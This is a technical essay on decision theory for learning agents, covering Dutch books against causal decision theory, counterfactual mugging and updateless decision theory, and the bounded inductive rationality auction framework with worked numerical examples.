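
The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's two expectations and its probability of one-boxing, all of which the agent knows too. The agent also observes nothing new between the two offers. An agent that will want to sell the contract no matter what it learns shouldn't buy it, even if, as Demski allows, considering an action may feel like learning that one will take it.

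The agent's possible loss depends on the probability p that it takes the action. The agent values a contract of this kind at 10p(1 − p), so the bookmaker can take at most that much. The limit is 2.5 at p = 0.5, about 0.1 at p = 0.01, and zero at p = 0. An agent can therefore hold very different expectations about an action it almost never takes while risking almost no money in bets.

*Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of the argument, uses Death in Damascus with a Death who always foresees where the traveller will go. While choosing, a traveller who follows causal decision theory (CDT) gives himself an even chance of surviving. He therefore pays 1 for a bet that returns 3 if he lives, expecting to gain 0.5 on average. Once he has chosen, he is sure that Death is waiting, so he sells the bet for 0.5 and loses 0.5 overall.

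*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which causal decision theory recommends an option that loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book with bets at different times.

### The causal decision theorist's answer

A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent will know what it is going to do. It knows how it values each action and that it takes the best one, so it gives that action probability 1 and every other action probability 0. The Dutch book then works only for the action the agent takes. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent is sure to two-box, both kinds of expectation are 1 for two-boxing. They differ only for one-boxing, and the bookmaker can't exploit a difference about an action with probability 0.

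Demski accepts that the argument doesn't apply to actions the agent is certain it won't take. But he thinks real agents are rarely certain, since they may not have finished working out which action they prefer. He also treats a decision theory as advice for any agent, including one that hesitates or explores, and here the advice makes such an agent lose money. Causal decision theorists themselves often defend their theory with cases that an agent following it could never get into.

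Demski points out that accepting the reply also means giving up the usual causal treatment of Death in Damascus. If the two expectations must agree about the action the agent takes, the traveller can't expect an even chance of surviving in the city he has settled on.

A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* raises a different objection, using a variant of the earlier cosmic-ray example in which only a damaged agent takes the worse of two paths. The left path has a payoff of 0, the right path has a payoff of −10, and being hit by a ray subtracts 1,000. The agent's counterfactual expectation for the right path is −10, but its conditional expectation is −1,010. If a bookmaker offered the agent a generous bet on going right unharmed, the agent might go right to win it, and going right would then no longer be a sign of damage.

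Demski answers with bets too small to change which path looks best. With a one-in-a-million chance of a ray, the agent loses 0.9 millionths of a unit. The Dutch book then still works, but its conclusion is less attractive, because −10 seems a much better estimate of the payoff an undamaged agent would get from the right path.

By this argument, the agent in repeated Newcomb should expect 1 from two-boxing even after it has one-boxed, and give up the estimate of 11. Demski adds that a short-sighted agent, or one that expects traps, may never have reason to make its two expectations match. In that case, its conditional expectations may be poorly informed too.

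### A bargain with the other side of a coin

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can collect the payoff of either action, but in counterfactual mugging, one payoff is available only in a world the agent has already ruled out.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) starts from the usual version of counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on tails. Omega explains all this when it asks for the money.

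An agent that decides before the toss prefers to pay, because this policy is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950,

while refusing is worth 0. After seeing tails, though, the agent knows that paying will cost it $100 and bring it nothing. An agent that updates on the coin and then compares its two options refuses. An updateless agent follows the policy its prior rates best, so it pays.

Many people would have promised beforehand to pay, but doubt that they should pay if they made no promise. Demski has argued that it is hard to call a single refusal irrational, because the refusal depends on the agent's initial prior, but he thinks refusing such offers forever would be a mistake.

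### A fresh coin every round

If Omega returns and tosses a new coin every week, an agent that always pays receives $10,000 in about half the weeks and loses $100 in the others. Over a thousand weeks, it gains about $4.95 million, while an agent that always refuses gains nothing.

An agent may still fail to learn this if it credits each payoff to a single act. It chooses whether to pay only when the coin lands tails. In those weeks, paying brings −100 and refusing brings 0, so it learns to refuse. Omega then stops giving it money on heads, and its average payoff falls from 4,950 to 0. The agent has a record of the earlier 10,000s, but it did nothing in the weeks when it received them, so it has no act to credit them to.

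The agent can learn to pay if it credits payoffs to policies. If it follows "always pay" for twenty weeks and "always refuse" for another twenty, a single heads while it is paying is enough to make paying look better, since 10,000 far outweighs nineteen payments of 100. The chance of no heads in twenty tosses is about one in a million. As in other trials that involve prediction, Omega has to know which policy the agent is following that week.

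This comparison works because the agent experiences heads and tails about equally often over many weeks. It can therefore observe a policy's average payoff, even though it never finds out what it would have received in a given week if the coin had landed differently.

Even so, Demski presents learning to pay in this problem as something a theory should guarantee, not as a proven result. A general agent would start without knowing that it faces this problem, so its prior would have to be broad enough for it to discover the rules. He says it is unclear whether anyone can construct a prior that allows this and also makes an updateless agent respond to what it learns.

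### One coin reused forever

Now suppose Omega tosses the coin only once. If it landed tails, Omega asks for $100 every week forever. If it landed heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, paying forever is worth $100,000 on heads and −$1,000 on tails, or $49,500 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays every week, for the same reason it would pay once.

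If the coin landed tails, an agent that pays every week has lost $10,000 after a hundred weeks and received nothing. Trying out policies doesn't help, because the agent loses $100 a week when it pays and nothing when it refuses. A learner that credits payoffs to policies would therefore refuse too, though it would have learned to pay if the coin were flipped again each week.

More rounds can't change the updateless agent's mind either. It learned in the first week that the coin had landed tails, and from then on it can foresee every request. It may hold no false beliefs, and it is right that its payments would have brought it a fortune if the coin had landed heads. The disagreement is about whether that fortune is still a reason to pay.

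Demski expects many people to start feeling foolish as the payments add up. To strengthen the feeling, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of π that the agent didn't know at first. Unlike the coin flip, the digit could not have turned out differently. One commenter on the essay would keep paying for the coin forever but leans towards never paying for the digit, because a world with a different digit of π would contradict itself.

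Others find the example less troubling because being asked for $100 every week is much like being asked once to agree to a recurring payment. If the agent should accept the single bargain, it is unclear why repeating the request should change the answer when it brings no new information. Demski later conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition.

### When an updateless agent uses what it sees

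Updateless agents can use their observations, because the policy they follow can make their actions depend on what they have seen. In the original two-worlds problem, if the agent is patient enough, the best policy according to its prior is to try B once and then keep the better action. An updateless agent follows this policy and learns B's value as well as any other agent would. Martín Soto, who has written about the limits of updatelessness, stresses that such an agent lets its later actions depend on information whenever that is best according to its prior.

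The prior stops favouring this when the agent's actions in one world matter in another. Demski illustrates the difference with an agent that gives equal probability to a world where only rainbows matter and one where only puppies matter, and that will find out which world it is in before it acts. Making rainbows is worth 100 in the first world, and making puppies is worth 90 in the second.

| Policy | Average value if each world counts only what happens there | Average value if each world also counts what happens in the other |
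|---|---|---|
| Make what matters in the actual world | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

In the first case, the agent makes whatever matters in the world it is in. In the second, rainbows in both worlds count by the rainbow world's standard, so making rainbows everywhere is worth 200 by that standard and 0 by the puppy world's. The average is 100, so the updateless agent makes rainbows even when it knows it is in the puppy world.

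Demski calls hypotheses of the second kind nosy neighbours. He thinks a broad prior will contain many of them, including worlds that reward the agent for how it behaves elsewhere, unless someone designs the prior to prevent this. A commenter replies that worlds that punish an action may balance those that reward it. Demski admits he overstated the problem but doesn't expect everything to cancel out.

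### Honouring old bargains for a limited time

Demski describes a condition called Eventual Learning as a possible compromise. At time t, the agent follows the policy that looks best according to the beliefs it had after f(t) observations, where f(t) grows without limit. The agent therefore eventually acts on every observation, though possibly after a delay.

Suppose that f(t) is t/10, rounded down, and the agent's only relevant observation each week is how the coin landed. With a fresh toss each week, an agent that already understands the problem always pays, because the beliefs it uses in week 100, for example, include only the first ten tosses and not the current one. If a single toss is reused every week, the agent pays for the first nine weeks, then refuses from week 10, when it begins to act on its observation that the coin landed tails. By then it has lost $900, but it would have received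 $90,000 if the coin had landed heads.

The length of the delay matters, because an agent with f(t) = t also meets the condition. Such an agent acts on every observation immediately and refuses to pay even with fresh coins. Demski therefore wants slower updating, but does not say how slow.

Any such cutoff lowers the expected value under the original prior. At a discount factor of 0.9, paying for nine weeks is worth about 30,300 before the toss, compared with 49,500 for paying forever. An agent that could bind itself beforehand would therefore remove the cutoff. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives this objection to an imaginary critic, who says that an updateless agent passes up payoffs in its own world only when its prior gives it a good reason.

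Demski answers that a reason from the prior is good only if the prior is good. In a thought experiment, we can stipulate that the coin is fair, but a real agent has to learn what problem it faces, starting from a prior that includes a lot of nonsense. He also notes that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would choose to remain updateless. If people can see that its refusal to learn is a problem, the agent might see it too and rewrite itself. He doesn't claim that every rational agent must satisfy Eventual Learning.

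Another approach, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and another researcher, treats the possible worlds as parties to a negotiation. In his example, the agent starts with $500 and Omega will ask for $100 up to five times, using one coin. The agent chooses how often to pay so as to maximise the product of its final wealth in the two worlds. This is Nash bargaining, a standard solution to bargaining problems.

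| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximised average wealth would pay all five times. The bargaining agent pays twice, because each further payment takes a larger share of what it has left in the tails world. Demski admits that the agent in the tails world gains nothing from this deal and so has no reason to agree. He has to assume that the deal belongs to a larger set of bargains that benefits the agent in both worlds.

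### Whether a general solution exists

Soto thinks these proposals hide the choice the agent has to make. If it acts on what it learns, it loses the benefits of bargains with other worlds and may be harmed by the information. If it doesn't, it may keep relying on a bad prior forever. It also can't sort safe updates from unsafe ones in advance, because any update might leave it worse off in some possible world. He would give up on a general solution and study which updates are likely to be dangerous in our own environment.

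Demski replies that the agent can accept such offers some of the time, which gives it part of the benefit without sacrificing too much in any one world. Soto agrees that the agent can treat different decisions differently, but says it still has to choose in each one. Demski sees no conflict with his own view. They still disagree about the value of general theory. Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes the agent for correcting its prior, provided that the resulting theory still produces sensible behavior when someone does.

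Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that the problem has much to do with learning. An ordinary Bayesian agent with a strange prior might, for example, avoid apples all its life because it expects a god to reward it after death. A reasonable prior would give such gods little weight, and Dai asks why it wouldn't also solve the problem for updateless agents. He sees no difficulty in how an updateless agent handles repeated mugging. He thinks working out what our priors should be is a task for philosophy, and that some answers may be better than others. He has also said he is unsure whether updateless decision theory is on the right track.

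Demski accepts that strange priors can mislead any Bayesian agent, but thinks updateless agents have a further, harder problem. An agent that updates can stop caring about a world once the evidence rules it out, but an updateless agent may keep choosing actions for their benefits in that world.

Kosoy agrees with Soto that no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, she compares the conflict to the problem of traps, where an agent that relies on its prior for safety can't discover every opportunity. She would have the agent keep relying on its prior about physical facts but learn about logical facts from experience. Taken at face value, this suggests that the agent should keep paying when Omega uses a coin and eventually stop when Omega uses a digit of π.

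For the physical part, Kosoy allows either ordinary Bayesian reasoning or infra-Bayesianism, a framework she developed with Alex Appel. Infra-Bayesianism deals with cases in which none of the agent's hypotheses describes the real world, as she explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). She has also defined a regret condition meant to capture the division between physics and logic. She believes this condition implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

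## Learning by testing promises instead of estimating counterfactuals

Several of the agents described so far went wrong because of the payoff they assigned to an action they didn't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) leaves such payoffs undefined. In every round, its agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a payoff between 0 and 1 for the option it takes.

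The agent could try out several rules for choosing and keep the one with the best average payoff, but this can favor a worse rule if the agent tests the rules in different situations. Suppose it sees two numbers in each round and receives the one it picks. One rule always picks the larger number. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5, or the larger number if neither is above 0.5. If the agent tests the first rule on the pair 0.1 and 0.4, and the second on the pair 0.6 and 0.9, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, even though the first rule never does worse on the same pair. Choosing at random which rule to test would remove this bias, but it requires a source of randomness that is independent of the numbers offered.

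Oesterheld and colleagues instead add a promise to each rule. Each of their "hypotheses" recommends an option in every round and promises a payoff for taking it. The rule that picks the larger number can promise 0.4 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second, and keep both promises. The other rule can promise no more than 0.6 for the second pair if it is to keep its promise. The agent can therefore prefer the better rule without having tested both on the same pair.

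### Two requirements

The agent also states an estimate of its own payoff in each round. Let e_t be this estimate in round t, and r_t the payoff the agent receives. The first requirement is no overestimation. Over T rounds, the average

(1/T) × [(e_1 − r_1) + (e_2 − r_2) + … + (e_T − r_T)]

must be at most 0 in the limit. For any margin, however small, there must be a round after which the average stays below that margin.

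The second requirement, coverage, concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in round t if its promise, h_t, is higher than e_t. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, and the hypothesis's record is

the sum of (r_t − h_t) over all rounds in which the agent tested it.

If a hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often, its record, measured in those rounds, must fall without bound. The agent may ignore a high promise only if it has repeatedly tested the hypothesis and found that the rewards fall short of what it promises.

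Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Always estimating 0 avoids overestimation whatever the agent chooses, and always estimating 1 satisfies coverage because no hypothesis can promise more. To meet both, the agent's estimates must be at least as high as the promises of every reliable hypothesis, and its payoffs must be at least as high as those estimates.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets both conditions. A BRIA has to cover every hypothesis in a set chosen beforehand, such as all programs that run within a certain time.

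### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent. Each hypothesis has some virtual money, and every round works as follows.

1. Each hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the payoff.
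4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

In the running example, with payoffs divided by ten to lie between 0 and 1, A has a payoff of 0.5, while B has a payoff of 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad one. One hypothesis recommends A and promises 0.5, and another recommends B and promises 0.9. Each starts with 2, and we leave out the allowances for now. In the bad world, the auction goes like this.

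| Round | Bid for A | Bid for B | Agent takes | Payoff | Money left to the B hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | B | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | B | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The B hypothesis still promises 0.9 in round 3, but it can no longer cover that amount. The A hypothesis pays 0.5 and gets 0.5 back, so it can keep winning forever. In the good world, the same B hypothesis would gain 0.1 in every round, and the agent would take B from the start.

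### Why every high promise gets tested

Without allowances, a good hypothesis that had bad luck early on might never get another chance. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, but the average amount the agent hands out per round must go to zero. For example, the agent can give hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(t × i²) in round t.

Suppose a hypothesis outpromised the agent infinitely often but won only finitely many auctions. After its last win it would only receive money, so its wealth would eventually exceed 1. From then on, it could always bid its full promise. Since the agent's estimate is the highest bid, the hypothesis could no longer outpromise the agent, which contradicts the assumption.

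The same accounting shows why the hypothesis's record must fall. Whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent does, it must have less than 1 available to bid, since otherwise it could have bid its full promise. If this keeps happening while its allowances grow without limit, it must be losing nearly all of them in tests.

If the B hypothesis is number 2 on the list, it receives 1/(4t) in round t. In the bad world, it has to save just over 0.5 to outbid the A hypothesis, and it loses all of that when it wins. If it wins in round 1,000, it will have saved enough to win again around round 7,400. In the good world, one win would return 1 for a bid of about 0.5, and the B hypothesis could then bid its full 0.9 and keep winning.

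A low initial opinion of B therefore can't keep a BRIA away from it forever, as it did the Bayesian agent with p = 0.05. But unlike the Bayesian agent, a BRIA never weighs the payoff it might lose in a trial against the value of the information, and it tests B whether or not enough rounds remain to make up the loss.

The agent loses little this way on average. No hypothesis can spend more than it has received, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total of all allowances. With the schedule above, the allowances total about 16 after 10,000 rounds and 24 after a million, so the average overestimate per round is at most about 0.0016 and 0.000024, respectively. Once the A hypothesis always has enough to cover its bid of 0.5, the agent's estimate never drops below 0.5, so any shortfall in its average payoff below 0.5 must shrink toward zero.

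The agent needs more computing power than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis could simulate the agent, it could promise 1 in every round and always recommend an option that the agent wasn't going to take. It would then outpromise the agent forever without ever being tested. The extra power can be small, because the agent can start with a few hypotheses and add others arbitrarily slowly. On AXRP, Oesterheld contrasts this with the published algorithm for logical inductors, which has to search for prices that balance the demands of all the traders.

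### Safe payoffs and unpredictable digits

Suppose that every round includes an option that pays at least some known amount whenever the agent takes it. A BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses then earns at least that amount on average, in the limit. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises the guaranteed amount. Its record can never drop below zero, so coverage allows it to outpromise the agent only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least as high as the guarantee. Because the agent does not overestimate on average in the limit, its average payoff must reach the guarantee too.

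Testing promises gives an answer in the repeated version of Newcomb's problem, where no evidence could show whether the boxes are fixed or linked. A hypothesis that recommends one box and promises 10 always keeps its promise. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises 11 gets only 1 in every test, 10 less than it promised. (Dividing these numbers by 11 would fit them to the theory's scale.) The agent learns to take one box without determining what taking both would have paid.

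A second result concerns payoffs that are determined by mathematics but too hard to compute. Suppose an agent can either take 0.6 for certain or make a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of π at position 10^100 is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical fact, so the only strategy it supports is to compute the digit and choose accordingly. An agent that can't compute the digit would seem to do better by taking the 0.6.

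A BRIA can learn this from a series of such bets. In round t, it chooses between a known amount, x_t, and the digit at position 2^t. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly that. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If half the digits in the second hypothesis's tests are 1s, its record rises by 0.01 per test on average, so the agent can't keep ignoring it. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of x_t and 0.5.

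Suppose x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. The agent's estimates must then average at least 0.55, and so must its payoffs. It would average 0.45 if it always took the known amount and 0.5 if it always bet on the digit. If it can't predict the digits, it can reach 0.55 only if, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it bets on the digit when x_t is 0.3 and takes the known amount when x_t is 0.6.

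The theorem requires that the digits look random to the agent, meaning that no method within its computing power can pick out in advance an infinite set of rounds in which the average payoff differs from 0.5. The digits of π seem to behave this way, though nobody has proved it. The theorem covers only what the agent must eventually learn, so it doesn't determine how to bet in the first round.

### An offer that depends on the agent's program

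Researchers who study bandits usually want an agent to have low regret, which compares the agent's payoffs with those it would have received from some alternative. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard, and their main example against it is the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent can take a safe option that pays 0.5 or a risky one that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this round and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets 0 whenever it takes the risky option.

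An agent that knew every mathematical fact would know the payoffs of both options, and therefore its own choice. If it knew it would take the safe option, the risky one would be worth 1 and it would take that instead. If it knew it would take the risky option, it would prefer the safe one. So no deterministic agent can both have this knowledge and choose the better option.

A BRIA does not have this difficulty. One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 0.5. The safe option always pays that amount, so the agent learns to take it in nearly every round. Yet the agent's regret is as high as it can be in this problem. After 100 safe choices the agent has earned 50, while the risky option "would have paid" 1 each time, for a total of 100.

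No deterministic agent can avoid regret here. Suppose it takes the safe option in a share s of rounds, which earns it s/2 per round. Always taking the safe option would have earned 0.5 per round, and always taking the risky one would have earned s if we hold the offers fixed. The agent's regret per round is therefore the larger of 0.5 and s, minus s/2.

| Share of safe choices | Average payoff | Regret per round |
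|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Regret is never below 0.25, and the agent that achieves this minimum earns only half of what it could have. The 100 that the first agent supposedly missed was never available, because the risky option pays only in rounds when the agent doesn't take it.

The problem simplifies an earlier one by Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which a seller offers two boxes at $1 each and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a purchase loses 25 cents on average. But a causal decision theorist treats the prediction as fixed, and always thinks at least one box is at least 50% likely to hold $3. That box seems to him worth at least $1.50, so he buys it. A BRIA that faced this offer every day could always avoid a loss by declining,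 so its average loss would go to zero.

### The case against requiring a coin toss

An agent can have low regret in the Simplified Adversarial Offer if it chooses by tossing a fair coin that the environment can't predict. The environment can then only simulate the choice with a toss of its own, so the risky option yields 1 half the time. Both options are therefore worth 0.5, and neither choice causes regret. Most guarantees of low regret against an adversary rely on this kind of randomisation.

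Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice, since an adversary could predict one only by knowing its program, its exact internal state and any noise from its hardware. But they think a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on this. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a deterministic program still has to choose, even when the seller knows its code and can predict it perfectly. A seller might also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes whenever she sees one.

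Their other objection applies even if the agent can randomise freely. Calculating regret involves varying the agent's actions while holding fixed everything that its probabilities bring about. On AXRP, Oesterheld illustrates this with two boxes that a predictor fills according to the agent's probability of taking the left one. For each percentage point, the predictor puts $1 million in each box, and the right box always holds an extra $1. An agent that always takes the left box gets $100 million per round and has a regret of $1, while one that always takes the right box gets $1 and has no regret. An agent that minimises regret must therefore learn to take the right box.

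If we remove the extra dollar, both boxes always hold the same amount, so regret is zero whatever the agent does. The agent could earn $100 million or nothing per round, and both outcomes would be equally good by this standard.

The objection about payoffs seems stronger than the one about coins, because it applies even if the coin works. A causal decision theorist could still defend regret by arguing that the right box holds a dollar more in any given round, but this only defends the choice within a round. It doesn't explain why a learner should settle on a habit that costs it almost $100 million every time.

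### Two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two exact copies of a BRIA play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects). A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 3 gets 3, because the other copy makes the same move. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 5 gets only 1, because the same hypothesis wins the other copy's auction in that round and makes it defect too. The defecting hypothesis runs out of money, and the copies learn to cooperate. Learners that minimise regret necessarily end up defecting in this game.

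Oesterheld and colleagues prove that play between agents that need not be copies can settle arbitrarily close to any mix of outcomes that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. Steady cooperation is therefore possible, but so is one player always cooperating while the other defects half the time, which gives the first an average of 1.5 and the second 4.

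The proof relies on the agents being free to choose when to test. In most rounds, both cooperate and neither tests anything. Occasionally, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than its own estimate, and the other defects in that round. When the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 5, it therefore always receives 1. The hypothesis's record falls, and the agent may ignore it. The agent would have received 5 if it had run the test in an ordinary round. The criterion requires infinitely many tests, but they don't have to be representative of the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

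It is less clear whether two such agents would cooperate if nobody arranged their tests. Oesterheld explained on AXRP that cooperation breaks down if hypotheses in one agent's auction can recommend defecting at times unrelated to what happens in the other's, such as whenever some pixel in the agent's view has a certain colour. In his experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He was still unsure whether cooperation could arise without fine-tuning the agents to be exact copies.

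### Good behaviour only in the long run

The two requirements don't constrain the agent's behavior over any finite number of rounds. How soon the agent behaves well depends on how soon the right hypothesis gets enough money, much as a Bayesian agent's progress depends on its prior. With allowances of 1/(t × i²), the tenth hypothesis on the list needs about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save up 0.5. If the allowances shrink more slowly, as 1/(√t × i²), it needs only about 660 rounds. But over a million rounds, the agent hands out a total of about 3,300 instead of 24, and unreliable hypotheses can spend this money on bad recommendations.

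The agent also never stops making odd choices. When pricing a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, it will sometimes follow a hypothesis that recommends paying the full dollar, though ever more rarely. A logical inductor can test a new trader with less risk, by giving it a tiny stake that hardly moves the market's prices. But as Oesterheld notes on AXRP, an agent can't follow a recommendation by a tiny amount. It has to either take the action or not, even if the result is a disaster.

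This makes the criterion dangerous where there are traps. Suppose in the bad world one trial of B leaves the agent with 0 forever. A hypothesis that recommends B and promises 0.9 outpromises an agent that earns 0.5 from A, so the agent must test it. With allowances of 1/(t × i²) and no starting money, the agent tests it by round 5. A Bayesian agent that gave the good world less than an even chance would not have tried B. The ruined agent still meets both requirements, because its estimates also fall towards 0 and every hypothesis that promises more keeps failing.

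### Judging each round alone

A BRIA tries to get the highest payoff in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. If taking a blue box gives a high payoff now but lowers the payoffs of the next thousand rounds, the agent still learns to take it.

The same limit affects some problems that involve prediction, such as the earlier one in which the agent gets a large bonus for being predicted to take the $5 bill instead of the $10 bill. Suppose the prediction is the share of past rounds in which the agent took the $5, and the agent learns the size of the bonus before each choice. It then knows exactly what it will get for taking each bill, and taking the $10 always brings $5 more in the current round. The result about guaranteed payoffs implies that it will take the $10 in nearly every round, so the bonus all but disappears. The agent avoids this in Newcomb's problem with a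 perfect predictor because the prediction matches its choice in the same round, including in tests.

On AXRP, Oesterheld suggests having hypotheses promise the discounted total of all later payoffs, and paying the winner bit by bit as those payoffs arrive. He thinks this would probably work, but with complications. A hypothesis with a good plan for the next hundred rounds can't count on winning every auction. If another hypothesis outbids it halfway through and chooses badly, the plan may fail, so the first hypothesis has to promise less from the start.

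*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, an essay based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, considers selling a sequence of actions to one bidder. If bidders never have to resell, one that starts rich can buy long stretches cheaply and use the income to keep everyone else out. Requiring them to sell to anyone who offers more creates a different problem. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss on the second day and pays 15 for heads or 5 for tails on the third. A sensible bidder pays 10 for it. If the coin lands heads, a second bidder (the hyena) offers slightly more than 10 and takes the 15, and if it lands tails, the hyena offers nothing. The first bidder then averages about 7.5 for its 10, so it has to bid less next time, and the agent may choose an action worth only 8 instead.

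The first bidder could protect itself by naming separate prices for heads and tails in advance. According to the essay, this is awkward because the bidder would have to track many details that don't affect which action is best. The essay suggests a separate prediction market to supply such information, but warns that tying the two markets too closely might bring back the original problem of bets on actions that nobody takes.

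## Learned priors and priors that state the knowledge directly

An agent that tries every action with a potentially high payoff eventually learns B's payoff, but it also falls into traps. It can avoid many of them by trying only actions that seem worth the risk, though its prior then determines which actions it never tries. That prior might reflect a general preference for simple hypotheses, experience from earlier tasks, or knowledge that a designer wrote in. A teacher can also correct the agent's estimates as it learns.

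To compare these sources, suppose the agent faces a long series of separate tasks, each the original two-worlds problem with g = 0.9. A always yields 5, while B yields 10 in a good task and 0 in a bad one. B is good in 30% of tasks, and the agent can't tell in advance which ones. Trying B once and then keeping the better action is worth 100 in a good task and 45 in a bad one, or 61.5 on average. Always taking A is worth 50.

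An agent that starts every task with a probability of 0.05 that B is good never tries B, because that probability is below the 0.09 threshold for a trial. The agent loses 11.5 per task in expected discounted payoff.

### A preference for simple worlds

A simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its description. If the good and bad worlds are equally simple, the agent gives the good world a probability of 0.5 and tries B. If the good world takes three more bits to describe, its probability is 1/9, or about 0.11, and the agent still tries B. With four more bits, the probability is 1/17, or about 0.06, and the agent never tries B. That fourth bit lowers its payoff by 11.5 per task. At g = 0.99, the agent tries B only if the good world takes at most six extra bits.

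The number of bits depends on the language the agent uses to describe worlds and is unrelated to how often B is good. A simplicity prior is more useful against elaborate traps, which usually take many extra bits to describe. Even then, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows that a bad choice of language can make a trap look very likely.

### Learning the prior from other tasks

The agent could instead estimate the share of good tasks from experience. Suppose its prior is equivalent to having seen 20 tasks, one of them good, so its initial estimate is 1/20 = 0.05. It then receives a record of 100 tasks in which other agents tried B, and B was good in 30. Its estimate rises to 31/120, or about 0.26, so it tries B in every new task and gains the full 11.5. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, because any value above the threshold leads to the same choice, and 10 good tasks out of the 100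 would have been enough to exceed it.

An agent with firmer beliefs needs a longer record. If it starts as if it had seen 50 good tasks in 1,000, the same record raises its estimate only to 80/1,100, or 0.07, and it still won't try B. The agent would need a record of about 200 tasks to change its choice.

A record of the agent's own tasks doesn't help, because the agent took A every time and A's payoffs can't change the odds. After a million tasks, the agent still starts the next one at 0.05.

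An agent that judges each task separately never tries B, but one that plans across tasks might. Suppose it thinks there is a 1/6 chance that B is good in 30% of tasks, and that otherwise B is never good. The chance that B is good in the first task is again 0.05, so trying it there lowers that task's expected payoff by 2.25. But if B turns out to be good, the agent knows that B is good in 30% of tasks, and it gains 11.5 in each later task. This adds 0.05 × 11.5 = 0.575 per later task to the value of the trial, so trying B raises the total expected payoff if at least four more tasks follow.

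In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) study learners that explore on purpose in their first tasks, estimate the prior from the results, and use it in later tasks. In one method, the learner repeats a single action in the opening rounds of a task, regardless of its payoff, and tries the other actions in other tasks.

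When payoffs are random, the learner needs at least two payoffs from the same task to distinguish variation within tasks from variation between them. Suppose an action pays 1 in half of all rounds and 0 in the rest. It might pay half the time in every task, or it might always pay in half of the tasks and never in the others. One payoff per task can't distinguish these cases, but two can, because they agree only half the time in the first case and always in the second. In the second case, the agent can try the action once and know what it will pay for the rest of the task.

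Their guarantees require many exploratory tasks. Halving the error in the estimated prior takes four times as many tasks. With independent actions that pay 0 or 1, the required number grows slightly faster than the square of the number of actions. With normally distributed payoffs, if the learner also has to estimate how the actions' values are correlated, the required number grows with the fourth power of the number of actions.

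Learning these correlations improved performance in simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues. Each task had ten rounds and six actions, in two groups of three whose values tended to rise and fall together. A learner that estimated only the average values soon did better than a Thompson sampler with a fixed, wrong prior, and a learner that also estimated the correlations did better still. However, the published curves use the best length of exploration at each point, which a real learner would have to guess.

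### What a wrong prior costs

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove how much a wrong prior can cost a Thompson sampler. They measure the error by total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to any event. For our agent's prior of 0.05 and the true share of 0.3, d is 0.25. If S is the largest possible gap between the average payoffs of the best and worst actions, then over H rounds the wrong prior changes the expected total payoff by at most

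2 × H² × d × S.

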